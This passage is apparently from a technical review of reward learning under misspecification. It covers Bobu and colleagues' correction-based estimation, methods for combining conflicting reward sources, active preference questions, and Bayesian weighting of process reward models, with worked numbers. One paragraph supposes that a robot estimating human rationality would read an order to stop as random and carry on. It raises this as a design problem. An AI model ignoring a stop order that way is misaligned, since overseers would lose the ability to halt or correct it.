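In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot estimates k together with the reward. If a correction is far from optimal under every reward hypothesis, the posterior moves towards low values of k, and the robot learns little from the correction.

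Suppose that a robot is carrying a cup, and a person pushes its arm down because she wants the cup near the table. The robot has no hypothesis about the table. It thinks she cares either about a laptop or about a vase, with equal probability, and considers three possible pushes:

| Push | Value if she cares about the laptop | Value if she cares about the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 3 |
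| Down | 1 | 0 |

A robot that assumes k = 2 becomes 88% sure that she cares about the laptop. A robot that gives equal probability to k = 2 and k = 0 concludes that her push was almost certainly random, and its confidence that she cares about the laptop rises only to 51%. If she had pushed left, its confidence would have risen to 80%.

This resembles tempering, because a lower k also weakens the evidence. But a learning rate applies to all the data. To keep the belief at 51% after the downward push, a robot that assumes k = 2 would need a learning rate of about 0.023, and a push to the left would then raise the belief only to 53%. Bobu and colleagues' robot can discount one push and still learn from the other. It can also estimate k by ordinary Bayesian updating, because every value of k gives a proper probability for each push, which a tempered likelihood generally does not. Choosing the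 learning rate by the usual Bayesian score failed in the regression experiments.

A low k does not show whether a feature is missing or the person is clumsy. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with many hypotheses can often explain a single correction fairly well and mistake the remaining misfit for noise. It might then need many varied corrections to reveal that none of its hypotheses explains them all. Their experiments used a robot arm and only small sets of hypotheses.

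A robot that learns less from a correction does not necessarily obey it. If Carey's agent estimated k, it would conclude from an order to stop that the human was acting at random, and it would carry on. Milli and colleagues' robot instead obeys when its predictions are poor. A designer who uses Bobu and colleagues' method therefore still has to specify what the robot does when k is low.

### Widening the posterior when sources conflict

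A conflict between two sources of information about a reward can be evidence of a wrong assumption. In an example from *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021), Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. Bayes' rule handles such conflicts badly. If one source puts the weight of a feature at 0 and the other at 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, a learner with a flat prior concludes that the weight is 5, with a standard deviation of 0.71. This estimate is narrower than either source's, even though a weight of 5 is very unlikely according to both.

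Krasheninnikov and colleagues widen the posterior deliberately. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw a random mixing proportion, such as 30%.
2. Simulate behaviour of which 30% follows the reward from one source and the rest follows the reward from the other.
3. Find the single reward that best explains this mixture, and repeat with other proportions.

They prove that no reward in the resulting posterior leads to a worse outcome than following the worse of the two sources. But if both sources agree on some aspect of behaviour, every reward in the posterior agrees with them, so any error the sources share remains.

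A broader version also combines the sources feature by feature, taking each weight from either one. If they differ on ten features, this gives 1,024 combinations, which include the true reward if at least one source is right about each feature, but it gives the agent less guidance. In a small cooking simulation, one source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. Cake and toast require dough, and making dough uses up the flour needed for pasta. An agent using the first method made dough, while one using the broader version left the flour alone because both sources might have been wrong about their favourite. Which method is better depends on how the sources went wrong, and the agent can't tell.

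### Asking about the features that people taught badly

More recent methods try to find which part of the reward is doubtful and ask about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, observe that people who demonstrate a task cannot attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget about the people nearby. Ordinary inference treats this neglect as evidence that the people nearby don't matter.

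Their robot uses an existing method to sort features into well taught, badly taught and irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught ones, assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero, and replaces its belief about the badly taught ones with a flat prior. It then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which she prefers, choosing the pairs whose answers should be most informative. Because of the flat prior, these pairs mostly differ in the badly taught features.

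In simulations with a robot arm, this method raised the reward of the robot's top-rated movements by 13.0% after five questions, compared with standard preference learning. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration. In a study with twelve people, the new prior helped, and so did telling them which feature the robot was unsure about. The researchers correctly sorted the features into well taught and badly taught for that study, so it did not test the effect of sorting errors. In the simulations, when the robot classed a well-taught feature as badly taught, it discarded good information and started from a worse estimate.

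Bobu and colleagues' robot could only detect that it did not understand a correction, while this robot can find a weak point and fix it. But this robot assumes that someone has already given it a list of every relevant feature. If distance to the table is not on the list, the robot will never ask about it.

### Weighting a finite set of reward models

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies explicit Bayesian weights to process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a language model's reasoning by estimating the probability that the reasoning will end in a correct answer. The reward hypotheses are a finite ensemble of predictors, and a separate network learns how much weight to give each one on a given problem.

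The training target for these weights is a tempered posterior. If a language model completes the reasoning N times from some step and succeeds K times, a predictor that gives a success probability r has likelihood proportional to

r^K × (1 − r)^(N − K)

The method then shifts weight towards the predictors with lower scores by multiplying each predictor's weight by exp(−r/β₂), where r is its score. A smaller β₂ makes the shift stronger. The shift counteracts a known bias that arises because the training labels often come from a stronger language model than the one that later uses the scores. If two equally weighted predictors give scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and β₂ = 0.5, the combined score falls from 0.70 to 0.62.

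On four image-and-text benchmarks, the average squared error of the scores fell from 0.209 to 0.173. Using the scores to pick the best of sixteen answers gave an average accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 55.0% for a standard process reward model and 54.3% for a majority vote. Omitting the tempered update lowered accuracy by about 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and omitting the shift towards lower scores lowered it by about 0.6 to 1.1. These gains are modest, but both steps appear to help.

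Success here means a correct answer, which is much easier to check than whether an agent has understood what a person wants. The method also assumes that some weighted average of the predictors is close to the truth. If every predictor outputs a chance of success of 0.5 or more when the true chance is 0.2, neither step can bring the score below 0.5.
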